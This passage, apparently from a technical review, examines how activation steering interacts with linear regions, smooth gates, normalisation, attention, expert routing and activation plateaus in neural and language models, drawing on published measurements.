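The average number of sides per region is 2 for two lines, 2.57 for three and 3.96 for a hundred. It approaches 2d, which is 4 in two dimensions. Each square in a grid also has 4 sides, and a d-dimensional cube has 2d faces. Earlier work had established the limit for single layers. Gaines and Bi extended it to deep networks, whose boundaries bend, by removing one unit at a time and counting the regions and faces that disappear. In their trained networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, the average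 was 9.80, just below the limit of 10.

They also proved that every region has at least d neighbours if the first hidden layer has at least d units. For such a ReLU network that takes a vector of 4,096 numbers, the average number of neighbours therefore lies between 4,096 and 8,192. If the network has 350,000 units, at most about 2% of them, on average, have a boundary that borders a given region. Only those units can be the first to switch when a steering vector pushes an activation out of the region. The number of neighbours doesn't determine how far away the boundaries are, because a region with 8,192 neighbours may be tiny or huge, and a straight line leaves it through just one of its boundaries.

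The average also counts every region once, including the many that no activation enters. Suppose nine regions have 4 neighbours each and contain no data, while a tenth has 14 neighbours and contains all the data. The average over regions is 5, but every activation is in a region with 14. Gaines and Bi found the same pattern, as a tendency, when they located 10,000 training points in the regions of three networks, trained on MNIST, small colour photographs and Californian house prices. Regions that contained data tended to have more than 2d neighbours. For MNIST, data points moved into such regions during training.

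Gaines and Bi cannot yet explain this fully. For the two image datasets, they analysed only the last layers, which took 5 or 10 inputs. They stopped the search after 8 million regions for the photographs and the house prices. They also leave open how skip connections change the geometry, so the figures for 4,096 dimensions apply to a plain ReLU network and not directly to a transformer.

### Counts in transformers

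In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) counted activation patterns in a transformer small enough to analyse completely. It has about 104,000 parameters and two layers, each with an MLP block of 256 ReLU units and no biases. McCann trained it to read sequences of three kinds of brackets and report the nesting depth and whether the sequence is still valid. Across 220,738 samples, the first MLP block showed 67,313 different patterns and the second 145,834.

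In the second block, each pattern therefore covers about 1.5 samples on average. Given the totals, at least 70,930 samples, nearly a third, must have had a pattern that no other sample shared. So even on a simple task, real activations are spread over very many regions, and a forecast that is exact in one region applies to few other samples.

The counts do not show how many boundaries lie between two activations, because two patterns count as different whether they differ in one unit or in a hundred. A larger sample could have raised the counts but not lowered them. McCann also looked at each block separately, so the counts leave out regions that the two blocks form together.

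Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, came closer to counting crossings along a steering line. They used Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers and 4,864 gates in each layer's MLP block. For pairs of prompts, they moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for the other. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates had different signs at the two ends of the line, although the model's output usually changed abruptly only once along the way.

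Moving all the way from one prompt's activation to the other's is the same as adding their difference at α = 1. This resembles steering with a vector from a single pair of prompts, except that the line ends at an activation the model produces on its own, which steering doesn't guarantee.

Janiak and colleagues call their count a weak lower bound on the number of boundaries crossed. It leaves out gates in all other layers and any gate that changes sign and then changes back before the end. But Qwen2's gates are smooth, so a sign change does not mark an exact boundary the way it would with ReLU.

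### Which steps stay inside one region

A rough calculation shows how short a step has to be. Suppose a layer has no biases and its units' input weights point in random directions. Each unit's boundary is a randomly oriented hyperplane through the origin, and the chance that it separates h from h + αv is the angle between these two vectors divided by 180°. In thousands of dimensions, a randomly chosen v is nearly perpendicular to h, so the length of the step determines the angle. The table gives the results for a layer of 4,864 ReLU units.

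| Length of the step relative to h | Angle between h and h + αv | Share of units that switch | Expected number out of 4,864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 25% | 1,216 |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 14.8% | 718 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 3.2% | 154 |
| 0.01 | 0.57° | 0.32% | 15 |
| 0.001 | 0.057° | 0.032% | 1.5 |

Steering experiments commonly use steps between 0.1 and 1 times the activation's length, which by this estimate switch more than a hundred units in a single layer. The expected number of switches falls below one only when the step is shorter than about 0.065% of the activation's length. To keep the expected total below one across 24 such layers, the step would have to be shorter than about 0.003%, assuming it kept the same relative length throughout.

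Trained weights are not random, so the actual numbers will differ. Units that are far below their threshold for most inputs will switch less often than in the table, and units whose input weights resemble v will switch more often. Still, the gate counts from Qwen2-0.5B are similar in size. By the table's random-weight calculation, two activations at right angles would differ in half of the gates, or 2,432.

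A step of ordinary length can stay inside one region in special cases. If a network has no biases and v points in the same direction as h, adding v only lengthens the activation and switches no units. Only units after the point where the vector is added can switch, so a vector added after the last MLP block also switches none.

A forecast can also remain useful after the step leaves its starting region. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026), a study of image models, cites a finding by Zhang and Wu that the gradient changes little between neighbouring regions, so a network may stay close to linear across many of them. These small changes can still add up over a long line, as they did when Sotoudeh and Thakur followed lines from images to altered versions of them.

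## Do language models without ReLU have region boundaries?

Most current open language models do not use ReLU, so they have no exact linear regions. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 use SwiGLU layers, and the older GPT models use the GELU function. A steering vector can still move a unit in these models from nearly closed to nearly open, but the slope changes gradually as the vector gets stronger, so a linear forecast is slightly wrong even at small strengths. Many of these models also switch between blocks of weights called experts. The boundaries between experts are sharper than those in a ReLU network, because the output itself can jump, not just its slope.

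Some recent language models still use a form of ReLU. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model with 31.6 billion parameters whose expert layers use squared ReLU, the function max(0, z)².

### Gates that open gradually

GELU and swish both multiply z by a gate between 0 and 1:

GELU(z) = Φ(z)·z

swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. Both functions have a gate of 1/2 at z = 0. The linear forecast depends on each function's slope, which changes as follows.

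| z | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of GELU | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Slope of swish | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

GELU and swish have a transition band around z = 0 instead of a sharp boundary. Most of the change in slope happens between about −1 and 1 for GELU and between about −1.5 and 1.5 for swish.

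Inside the band, the second derivative gives the error of the forecast. It is the rate at which the slope changes, and at z = 0 it is about 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for swish. If steering moves a unit's pre-activation by αs from zero, and the unit has output weight a, then

true output − forecast ≈ 0.40·a(αs)² for GELU, and 0.25·a(αs)² for swish.

With a = 1 and a move of 0.5, these estimates are 0.100 and 0.063, and the exact errors are 0.096 and 0.061. Because the error grows with the square of the strength, halving α cuts it to about a quarter, but no positive strength makes it zero. Moving from z = 0.5 to z = 1 produces no error in a ReLU unit but an error of 0.05 in a swish unit. The certificates for ReLU networks, which guarantee an exact forecast within some distance, therefore have no counterpart here.

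Smooth and sharp gates differ little when the move is long. A unit that starts well below the band and ends well above it has nearly the same error as a ReLU unit, a(α|s| − |z|), because the slope changes by 1 in total for both gates and the smooth change is symmetric about zero. The sign changes that Janiak and colleagues counted in Qwen2-0.5B are therefore still informative. A change from −3 to 3 affects the forecast much as crossing a ReLU boundary would, while one from −0.1 to 0.1 hardly matters.

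Squared ReLU has exact boundaries, at the same switching strengths as ReLU. Its slope is 0 for negative z and 2z for positive z, so unlike ReLU's slope, it doesn't jump at the boundary. Within a region, each unit that is on is quadratic. The linear forecast for a unit that stays on is off by exactly a(αs)², and a unit that turns on at strength αᵢ adds as²(α − αᵢ)² to the error. One squared-ReLU layer is therefore piecewise quadratic in α.

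### A product inside every SwiGLU unit

SwiGLU is also close to piecewise quadratic, for a different reason. The layer computes

SwiGLU(x) = D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx).

Each unit has two sets of input weights, a row l of L and a row r of R, and its output is swish(l·x)(r·x). When l·x is well above zero, swish(l·x) is almost l·x, so the unit computes roughly (l·x)(r·x). When l·x is well below zero, swish(l·x) is close to zero, so the unit contributes almost nothing unless r·x is very large.

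Now replace x with x + αv. The output of a wide-open unit becomes

(l·x + α l·v)(r·x + α r·v) = (l·x)(r·x) + α[(l·x)(r·v) + (r·x)(l·v)] + α²(l·v)(r·v).

The linear forecast includes the first two terms and omits the third. If a unit has l·x = 8 and r·x = 2, and a vector raises each by 1 per unit of α, then at α = 2 the forecast is 16 + 2·(8 + 2) = 36 and the true output is 10 × 4 = 40. The gate is more than 99.9% open throughout, so a change in the gate cannot explain the error.

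The size of this error depends on how much steering changes the two factors. If both grow by 10%, their product grows by 21% and the forecast is 20%. If both double, the product grows by 300%, compared with a forecast of 200%. When v is perpendicular to r or to l, the missing term is zero, and the forecast for a wide-open unit remains accurate at any steering strength that keeps it open.

Near l·x = 0, the swish's curvature and the product both contribute to the error, which is about α²[0.25(l·v)²(r·x) + 0.5(l·v)(r·v)]. A gate that is just opening therefore affects the error more when r·x is large. Adding the quadratic term to the forecast would remove most of the error for units that stay open, but not for those that cross the band. In a bilinear layer, which has the product without the swish, the forecast with the quadratic term would hold for every unit.

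### Normalisation removes the length

A transformer normalises the input to each attention layer and MLP block. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Doubling the activation therefore has almost no effect on what the block receives.

Adding a steering vector v changes both the length and the direction of h. The table shows how much of h and v remains after normalisation, relative to an unsteered activation of length 1. It applies when v is perpendicular to h, and it leaves out the learned constants.

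| Length of αv relative to h | Amount of h left | Amount of v added | Linear forecast for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.995 | 10 |

At a relative strength of 1, the linear forecast overstates the steering vector v by 41% before the signal reaches any unit. It also omits the 29% reduction in the original activation. At a relative strength of 10, little remains except the direction of v.

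Each later block then receives an input of bounded size, so its output is bounded too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to derive how a transformer's next-token probabilities behave as α grows without bound. In their simplified model, which has no normalisation, all the probability moves to the tokens that v favours most. In a real transformer, the scores stay bounded and the probabilities approach a limit.

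Normalisation doesn't move the boundaries of the block that directly follows it if that block has no biases. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any pre-activation, so −zᵢ/sᵢ still gives the strength at which a pre-activation reaches zero. The only change is that the path between those points is no longer straight.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traces a weak steering effect to one normalisation step. In the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math, vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 improved performance less than those for neighbouring layers. The researchers trained new vectors at each point between the MLP blocks of layers 24 and 25. The gap closed once they inserted the vector after layer 25's input normalisation.

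Length still has some influence. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could identify concepts from an activation's direction about as well as from the full activation, but hardly better than chance from its length alone. Yet at high steering strength, restoring the steered activation to its original length could harm the model's text and abilities more than letting it grow, possibly because later blocks add outputs of limited size to the residual stream, which change the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

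### Attention reroutes between tokens

In an attention layer, each token has a query vector, and every token it can attend to has a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. The softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) analysed the simplest case, in which the steering vector is added only to the query. Each token's attention score then changes in proportion to the steering strength, at a rate that depends on the token's key. If all scores change equally, the attention weights stay the same. If two tokens' scores change by different amounts, the ratio between their weights changes exponentially with the strength.

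Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and each step of 1 in α raises the second token's score by 1 relative to the first. The linear forecast for the second weight at α = 4 is 0.46, but the true weight is 0.86. The forecast fails because the second token overtakes the first at about α = 2.2. This is again a soft boundary, with attention moving from one token to the other over a range of α.

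In tests by Luo and colleagues, with contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and more often at higher strengths. The researchers could not simply prevent this, because a query vector acts only through the attention weights. Removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variation among keys eliminated most of the steering effect. Blocking only shifts from the important tokens to the rest preserved over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage to other abilities by a factor of 5 to 7.

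The effect of steering the residual stream is harder to predict because the added vector changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once. If the vector is present at both tokens, the attention score multiplies a steered query by a steered key, so it is quadratic in the steering strength α even before the softmax (ignoring normalisation).

### Two attempts to restore exact regions

One way to recover linear regions is to replace a model's smooth parts with ReLU networks that approximate them. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) replaces each activation function with a small ReLU network, so that the whole network's output changes by less than a chosen ε on every input in a dataset. This relies on the theorem that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set.

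This has two weaknesses for steering. The guarantee covers only the dataset, and steering can push activations to places that no input in the dataset reaches. The regions also depend on ε. If swish is approximated by straight pieces that meet the curve at their ends, the pieces near z = 0 can be at most about 4√ε wide. That is 0.4 for an error of 0.01 and 0.04 for an error of 0.0001, so making the error a hundred times smaller gives ten times as many boundaries there. The number of boundaries on a steering line would then depend mostly on the chosen ε.

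Attention needs a separate assumption. Ma and Wolfinger prove that exact regions exist for a transformer with piecewise-linear activation functions that reads a single token. The token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so attention is a linear map. The theorem's formulas omit normalisation. For longer texts, Ma and Wolfinger keep the softmax and treat the influence of other tokens as a displacement that moves the activation from one region to another.

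They also describe exact boundaries that every language model has. The last layer computes each token's score as a linear function of the final activation, so flat boundaries divide the space of final activations into regions, one for each token that can score highest. The scores change smoothly across these boundaries, and only the top token changes abruptly.

*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* analyzes attention using tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking the maximum replaces addition. It divides the attention scores by a temperature and lets the temperature go to zero. In that limit, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, and the space of queries splits into one region for each winning token, with flat boundaries between regions. Within a region, attention returns the winning token's value vector unchanged.

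This result assumes fixed keys, and its extension to whole transformers also assumes ReLU in the MLP blocks and no normalisation. Steering only the last token's query would keep the keys fixed, but adding v to the residual stream at every token would change them.

At a realistic temperature, the same token still has the highest score, and the error of the approximation shrinks exponentially with distance from the boundaries. A token whose score is 5 below the highest gets less than 1% of the top token's weight. But a head that spreads its attention over ten or twenty tokens is far from this limit, so the hard regions predict the effect of steering poorly for such heads.

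### Experts and real jumps

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts. For each token, a small linear map, the router, gives each expert a score. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by a function of the scores. Nemotron 3 Nano runs 6 of 128 experts for each token, plus 2 that are always active. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger model in the same family, which uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token.

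A boundary lies wherever the last selected expert and the first one left out have the same weight. Their outputs generally differ, so swapping them makes the combined output jump. If the shared weight is 0.3 and the two experts would contribute 5 and 1, the swap changes the output by 0.3 × (1 − 5) = −1.2, however small the step that causes it. The error of the linear forecast therefore starts at −1.2, rather than at zero as it does at a ReLU boundary, and the Jacobian at the unsteered activation contains no information about the new expert.

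Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, measured such a jump in a small image model with 32 experts, 4 of them active. They moved an input across a boundary in ever smaller steps, and the difference in output did not shrink to zero. They also proved that an activation drifting at random will almost surely reach a boundary, and that the first one it reaches is a tie between just two experts.

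Steering follows a straight line, so for the first router after the steering point one can compute the crossing. With Rᵢ for expert i's router weights and no router biases, a selected expert i and an unselected expert j tie at

α = (Rᵢ·h − Rⱼ·h) / (Rⱼ·v − Rᵢ·v).

The first swap happens when the strength reaches the smallest positive value over all such pairs. If v has the same dot product with every expert's router weights, this router does not swap experts, however large α is.

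Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, measured how much steering changes router scores in Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8 experts in each layer. In the second half of the model, the cosine distance between the lists of scores with and without steering (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them) ranged from 0.038 to 0.119, or angles of about 16° to 28°. If the scores behaved like random numbers, two experts picked at random would change order in 9% to 16% of cases. The number of experts that steering actually replaces depends on how close the scores near the cut-off are, and nobody appears to have published a count.

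Other experiments show that changing experts can have large effects. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that, in a model that runs 8 experts per token, choosing them at random raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1,667%. Keeping the right experts but ignoring their weights raised it by 50%. Random choice is much more drastic than swapping two experts with nearly equal scores, so we can't infer from these figures how much a typical steering vector would disturb the model.

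One can also steer through the router alone. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) does so by setting the scores of chosen experts above all others. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) forces tokens onto the experts that a concept's words normally use. Sending a colon in computer code to the experts that handle colons in clock times made the share of digits in the text that followed 44 times as high as sending it to randomly chosen experts. Experts associated with religion in Chinese text made English religious words 7 times as likely, though the generated text changed little.

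Ordinary steering may not need these swaps. Zhang and colleagues found that routing differed far more between coding and translation requests than it did when they added a prefix that makes the model refuse. They therefore removed from v every component that affects the router's scores, and corrected the drift that reappears in later layers. Across six models, average accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, rose from 41.0% to 58.6%. An existing steering method reached 42.2%, but it also constructs its vectors differently, so routing may not account for the whole gap.

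In a second test, they steered models to replace one stored fact with another. When they kept the original experts, the new fact became more likely than the old one in 96.3% of cases, compared with 28.8% for the existing method. But the steering also affected neighbouring facts. The models preferred the correct answer about a neighbouring fact only 22.9% of the time, down from 85.0% without steering.

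Tran Huu and colleagues remove the jumps in the layer's output by letting experts just below the cut-off contribute a little, with a weight that rises smoothly from zero as their scores approach it. This activates about half an extra expert per token on average. In a small language model trained this way, perplexity on unseen text fell from 35.5 to 34.4.

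## Does crossing region boundaries make behaviour change abruptly?

Crossing a single region boundary rarely changes a model's behaviour abruptly, because the output is continuous at the boundary and only its slope jumps, usually by a small amount. Along some lines through a language model's activations, however, the output hardly changes for a long stretch and then changes almost completely within a short one. Experiments on GPT-2 Large trace these abrupt changes to the MLP blocks, where units also switch on or off at a higher rate around the change. Hundreds or thousands of units can switch for a single change in behaviour, so most crossings have no visible effect.

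### From continuous scores to a different text

In a network without experts, the token scores are continuous in the steering strength α, but the text can change abruptly because generation picks one token at a time. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the score of "Sure" is 5 − α and the score of "Sorry" is 3 + α. Between α = 0.99 and α = 1.01, each score changes by only 0.02, but the first word of the reply changes from "Sure" to "Sorry".

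The top token can change without any unit switching, because within a linear region the scores of two tokens are straight lines that can cross. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a decision boundary as the set of inputs where two or more classes tie for the highest probability. A decision boundary can run through a linear region, and a region boundary can lie where one token is much more probable than all the others. Ma and Wolfinger label each linear region with the top token it leads to. Many neighbouring regions can share a label, and crossing between them doesn't change the next token.

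Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can alter the rest of the reply. Rounding errors, which act like a tiny unplanned steering vector, can cause such a change. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can change when a server processes several requests together, and that a difference in the last digit can change which token scores highest if the top two scores nearly tie.

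*Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) measured how close the ties are. It used speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by checking several guessed tokens in one pass and should reproduce the greedy text exactly. Of 2,700 texts of 100 tokens, 161 differed from the greedy text, splitting from it at 47 distinct points. At those points, the median gap between the two highest token scores was 0 and the largest was 0.023, compared with a median of 3.0 over all positions. Two thirds of the 161 texts later shared a run of eight tokens with the greedy text again.

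The split can affect most of a reply. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), three prompts were run once alone and once in a batch of 32. With 16-bit numbers, the two replies to each prompt diverged within 14 steps, and 91 to 119 of their 128 tokens differed. With 32-bit numbers, the replies did not change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing only the hardware and batch size changed a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens.

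Two differently worded texts can express the same behaviour, such as refusing a request. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) therefore also measures how often the final answers agree when the wording differs. A steering experiment needs the same check.

If the program samples tokens at random instead, the probability of any particular reply is continuous in α. It can still change steeply, because small effects accumulate over a long reply. If steering adds a 1% chance at each token of changing the topic, a 200-token reply will change topic about 87% of the time.

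### How much one kink can do

When a unit in a single ReLU layer switches, the slope of a score changes by aᵢ|sᵢ|, the unit's output weight times the size of its own slope. A sudden rise requires many such changes to add up. Suppose a score is flat, rises by 10 while α increases by 0.1, and is then flat again. Its slope during the rise is 100, so the units that switch at the start must together add 100 to the slope, and those that switch at the end must together subtract 100.

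If each switch changes the slope by 0.5, a rise with a slope of 100 takes at least 200 switches in the same direction at each end. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and n switches typically change the slope by about 0.5√n in total. A slope of 100 would then take about 40,000 switches. One unit with very large weights could also produce the rise. Whether the output jumps therefore depends less on the number of boundaries on a line than on their spacing and the output weights of the units.

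### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described the flat stretches in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* and called them activation plateaus. They ran GPT-2 small on 10-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's activation near the start of the network towards a random direction, to avoid changing its length. They then measured the change in next-token probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

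The probabilities barely changed until the rotation away from a real activation reached about 40°. They changed from the first few degrees when the starting point was an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Plateaus therefore surround the activations that the model produces on text, not every point in the space.

Adding a perpendicular vector 0.84 times as long as h, a length within the usual range of steering strengths, turns h by 40°. By the random-weight estimate in an earlier section, this rotation would switch 22% of a layer's units on or off, or about 680 of the 3,072 in each of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks. Even if this rough estimate is several times too high, many units change state while the output stays nearly the same.

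Heimersheim and Mendel expected plateaus because of superposition, the theory that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions would then overlap, so each active feature would produce weak false signals in others, which the network would need to suppress. A random perturbation spreads over thousands of features and may change each one too little to pass the suppression threshold, while a perturbation concentrated on a few features should pass it at a smaller size.

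Their first test of this second prediction had a flaw. Moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that both directions also subtract the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. When they used the difference between two other activations, real and artificial directions gave almost the same result. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in its finding.

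Lee and Heimersheim still found the plateaus. Averaged over about 2 million tokens, their curves were flat at first and then rose roughly in a straight line. But an average can hide sudden changes if they happen at a different strength for each token. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, looked at individual curves and found a step-like rise after the plateau. They measured the distance between final-layer activations because KL divergence tended to hide the plateaus' structure, so how abrupt a change looks depends partly on the measure.

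They also built artificial activations from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into parts. Even when the artificial activations matched real ones in how often features occur and the angles between them, the plateaus around them were less pronounced. Steering also creates artificial activations, so a steered activation may be less protected against further changes than the original.

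### One sharp change between two prompts

Janiak and colleagues also measured the output along the same lines between prompts where they had counted gates. At 50 evenly spaced points, they recorded how far the final-layer activation had moved from its starting value. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". The output stayed near its starting value, changed sharply, and then stayed near its final value. The difference in score between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve.

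Between the activations for similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that the two activations lie on the same plateau, which they call a stable region.

They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from English books, with OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion. The change was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In untrained models, the curves were close to straight lines. Two-dimensional slices through the activations of OLMo-7B showed a smooth gradient before training and distinct areas with narrow borders afterwards.

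The slope at the starting point of such a line is close to zero, so a linear forecast from there predicts almost no effect at any strength. Its error is largest just after the sharp change. A forecast made from inside the narrow border would instead greatly overstate the effect of a long step.

The plateaus may depend more on the last token than on the meaning of the whole prompt. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs of prompts with the most gradual curves all shared a last token, even when the preceding text was unrelated, while the pairs with the sharpest curves ended in different tokens. The experiment changed only the last token's activation after the first layer, when it may hold little information about the rest of the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues changed the activation after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle.

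### Finding the source in GPT-2 Large

In October 2025, researchers looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved that token's activation from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. The plateaus formed gradually, as each layer made the flat parts flatter and the change between them sharper. The number of layers between the intervention and the measurement mattered most.

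To separate the effects of the attention and MLP layers, they froze the outputs of one kind at their average over the whole line. Freezing the attention outputs hardly changed the curves, but freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus. A version of the model without normalisation had almost the same plateaus, though it was retrained from a model that had normalisation. Attention could produce plateaus in principle, because the softmax levels off when one score is far above or below the rest, but it was not needed to produce them in this model.

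Many layers can together produce a sharp change even if no single layer does. If each layer stretches distances in the middle of the line by 10%, 30 layers stretch them by a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17. This can happen with smooth gates as well as ReLU gates, so no layer needs a sharp boundary.

The researchers also measured the size of the MLP blocks' Jacobians and the density of gate changes along the line. The overall size of the Jacobian peaked at the sharp change, so the blocks were most sensitive there. To calculate the density of gate changes, the researchers counted a GELU unit as on if its output was positive, compared the on/off patterns at neighbouring points, and divided the number of differences by the distance the block's input had moved. This density rose moderately at the sharp change, fairly consistently across layers. It did not rise elsewhere on the line, or at all for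 prompts without plateaus. The published curves come from example pairs of prompts, so it is unclear how often the pattern holds.

### Leaving the plateau along a meaningful direction

The distance to the edge of a plateau may differ between steering vectors and random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this distance in six models from different families, with Gemma-2-9B as the main one. They used contrasting sets of prompts to build 33 directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, and for natural and programming languages. They rotated an early activation towards each direction and recorded the plateau-breaking angle, which is the angle at which the change near the end of the network first exceeds a threshold.

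They also rotated towards mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the two components of a mixture at the point where it breaks the plateau, each divided by the amount that breaks the plateau alone. The measured points fit the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, only the overall size of the perturbation matters once both directions are on the same scale. If p is greater than 2, the model responds more to either pure direction than to a mixture. As p grows without limit, the two directions have independent thresholds. On this curve, the breaking size for an equal mixture is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times that for a pure direction. This factor is 1 for p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

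| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast between sets of prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen for a large effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Directions of greatest variation in the activations | 1.97 | 2.03 |

With p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only 4.6% larger than a pure direction to break the plateau. The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the model, layer, threshold or measure of change, and when they added a vector instead of rotating. As they turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2.

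The linear forecast would not normally produce this pattern. It predicts a change of size α‖Jv‖, so the perturbations that reach a given threshold form an ellipse. If the ellipse's axes line up with the two directions, p is exactly 2. A tilted ellipse could give a higher or lower value for one pair, but tilt would not easily explain why meaningful directions give higher values across hundreds of pairs.

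Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the pattern feature-specific error correction, in which the network suppresses generic noise but still responds to its own features. A quadratic response, with p = 2, can single out at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, which is too few under superposition. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 along moderately misaligned directions. The true value in language models may therefore be higher than 2.3 if contrastive directions only approximate the model's features.

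The plateaus could also reflect a general robustness that training produces, or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface where real activations lie. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest p found some that did not behave like features, so a high p alone does not identify a feature.

The results suggest that a steering vector along a meaningful direction leaves the plateau at a somewhat lower strength than one that spreads the same effect over several directions. In one Gemma-2-9B example, the wealth and gender directions both changed later layers more than random directions did. After a 30° rotation towards poverty, the model continued "The other day I met someone who" by describing a man with no money for food. Random vectors of the same length are therefore a poor guide to the strength at which a steering vector will start to work.

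Findings on Gemma conflict. Janiak and colleagues saw similar plateaus in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but named Gemma as a notable exception, without giving details. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. The two groups may have used different versions of Gemma. They also used different methods: the first moved activations between prompts, and the second rotated them towards chosen directions. The fitted values of p do not settle the disagreement, because any curve that reaches the threshold has a plateau-breaking angle, even a straight one.

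### Steering from one basin to another

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested steering more directly. They moved activations around a circle and measured how fast the output of a block of layers moved in response. They call an area where the output moves slowly a basin, and the faster area between two basins a barrier. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, barriers separated pairs of real activations but generally not pairs of artificial ones. When the block was a single layer, they found no significant difference between real and artificial activations, which fits the gradual build-up in GPT-2 Large. They attribute the effect mainly to the MLP blocks.

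In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant replies lay in different basins along the refusal direction. Moving only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and later tokens mostly stayed in that basin. Part of this lasting effect may come from the text, since a reply that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one.

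In a second experiment, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. As the activation moved along the steering direction from one basin to the next, the top token changed from English to Chinese. They then chose the steering strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table gives their results on 10,000 tokens of web text. The remaining outputs, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

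| How they chose the strength | Top token Chinese | Top token in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, untuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength for all tokens | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Slowest point of the next basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The gain over a single tuned strength is modest, but it supports the idea that a fixed vector sometimes falls short of a basin or overshoots it. The method has to run part of the model at many points on the circle to find the basin, so it does not predict the effect from the unsteered activation alone. Finlayson and colleagues did not count gate changes, so their results concern plateaus and not linear regions.

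### The polytope lens

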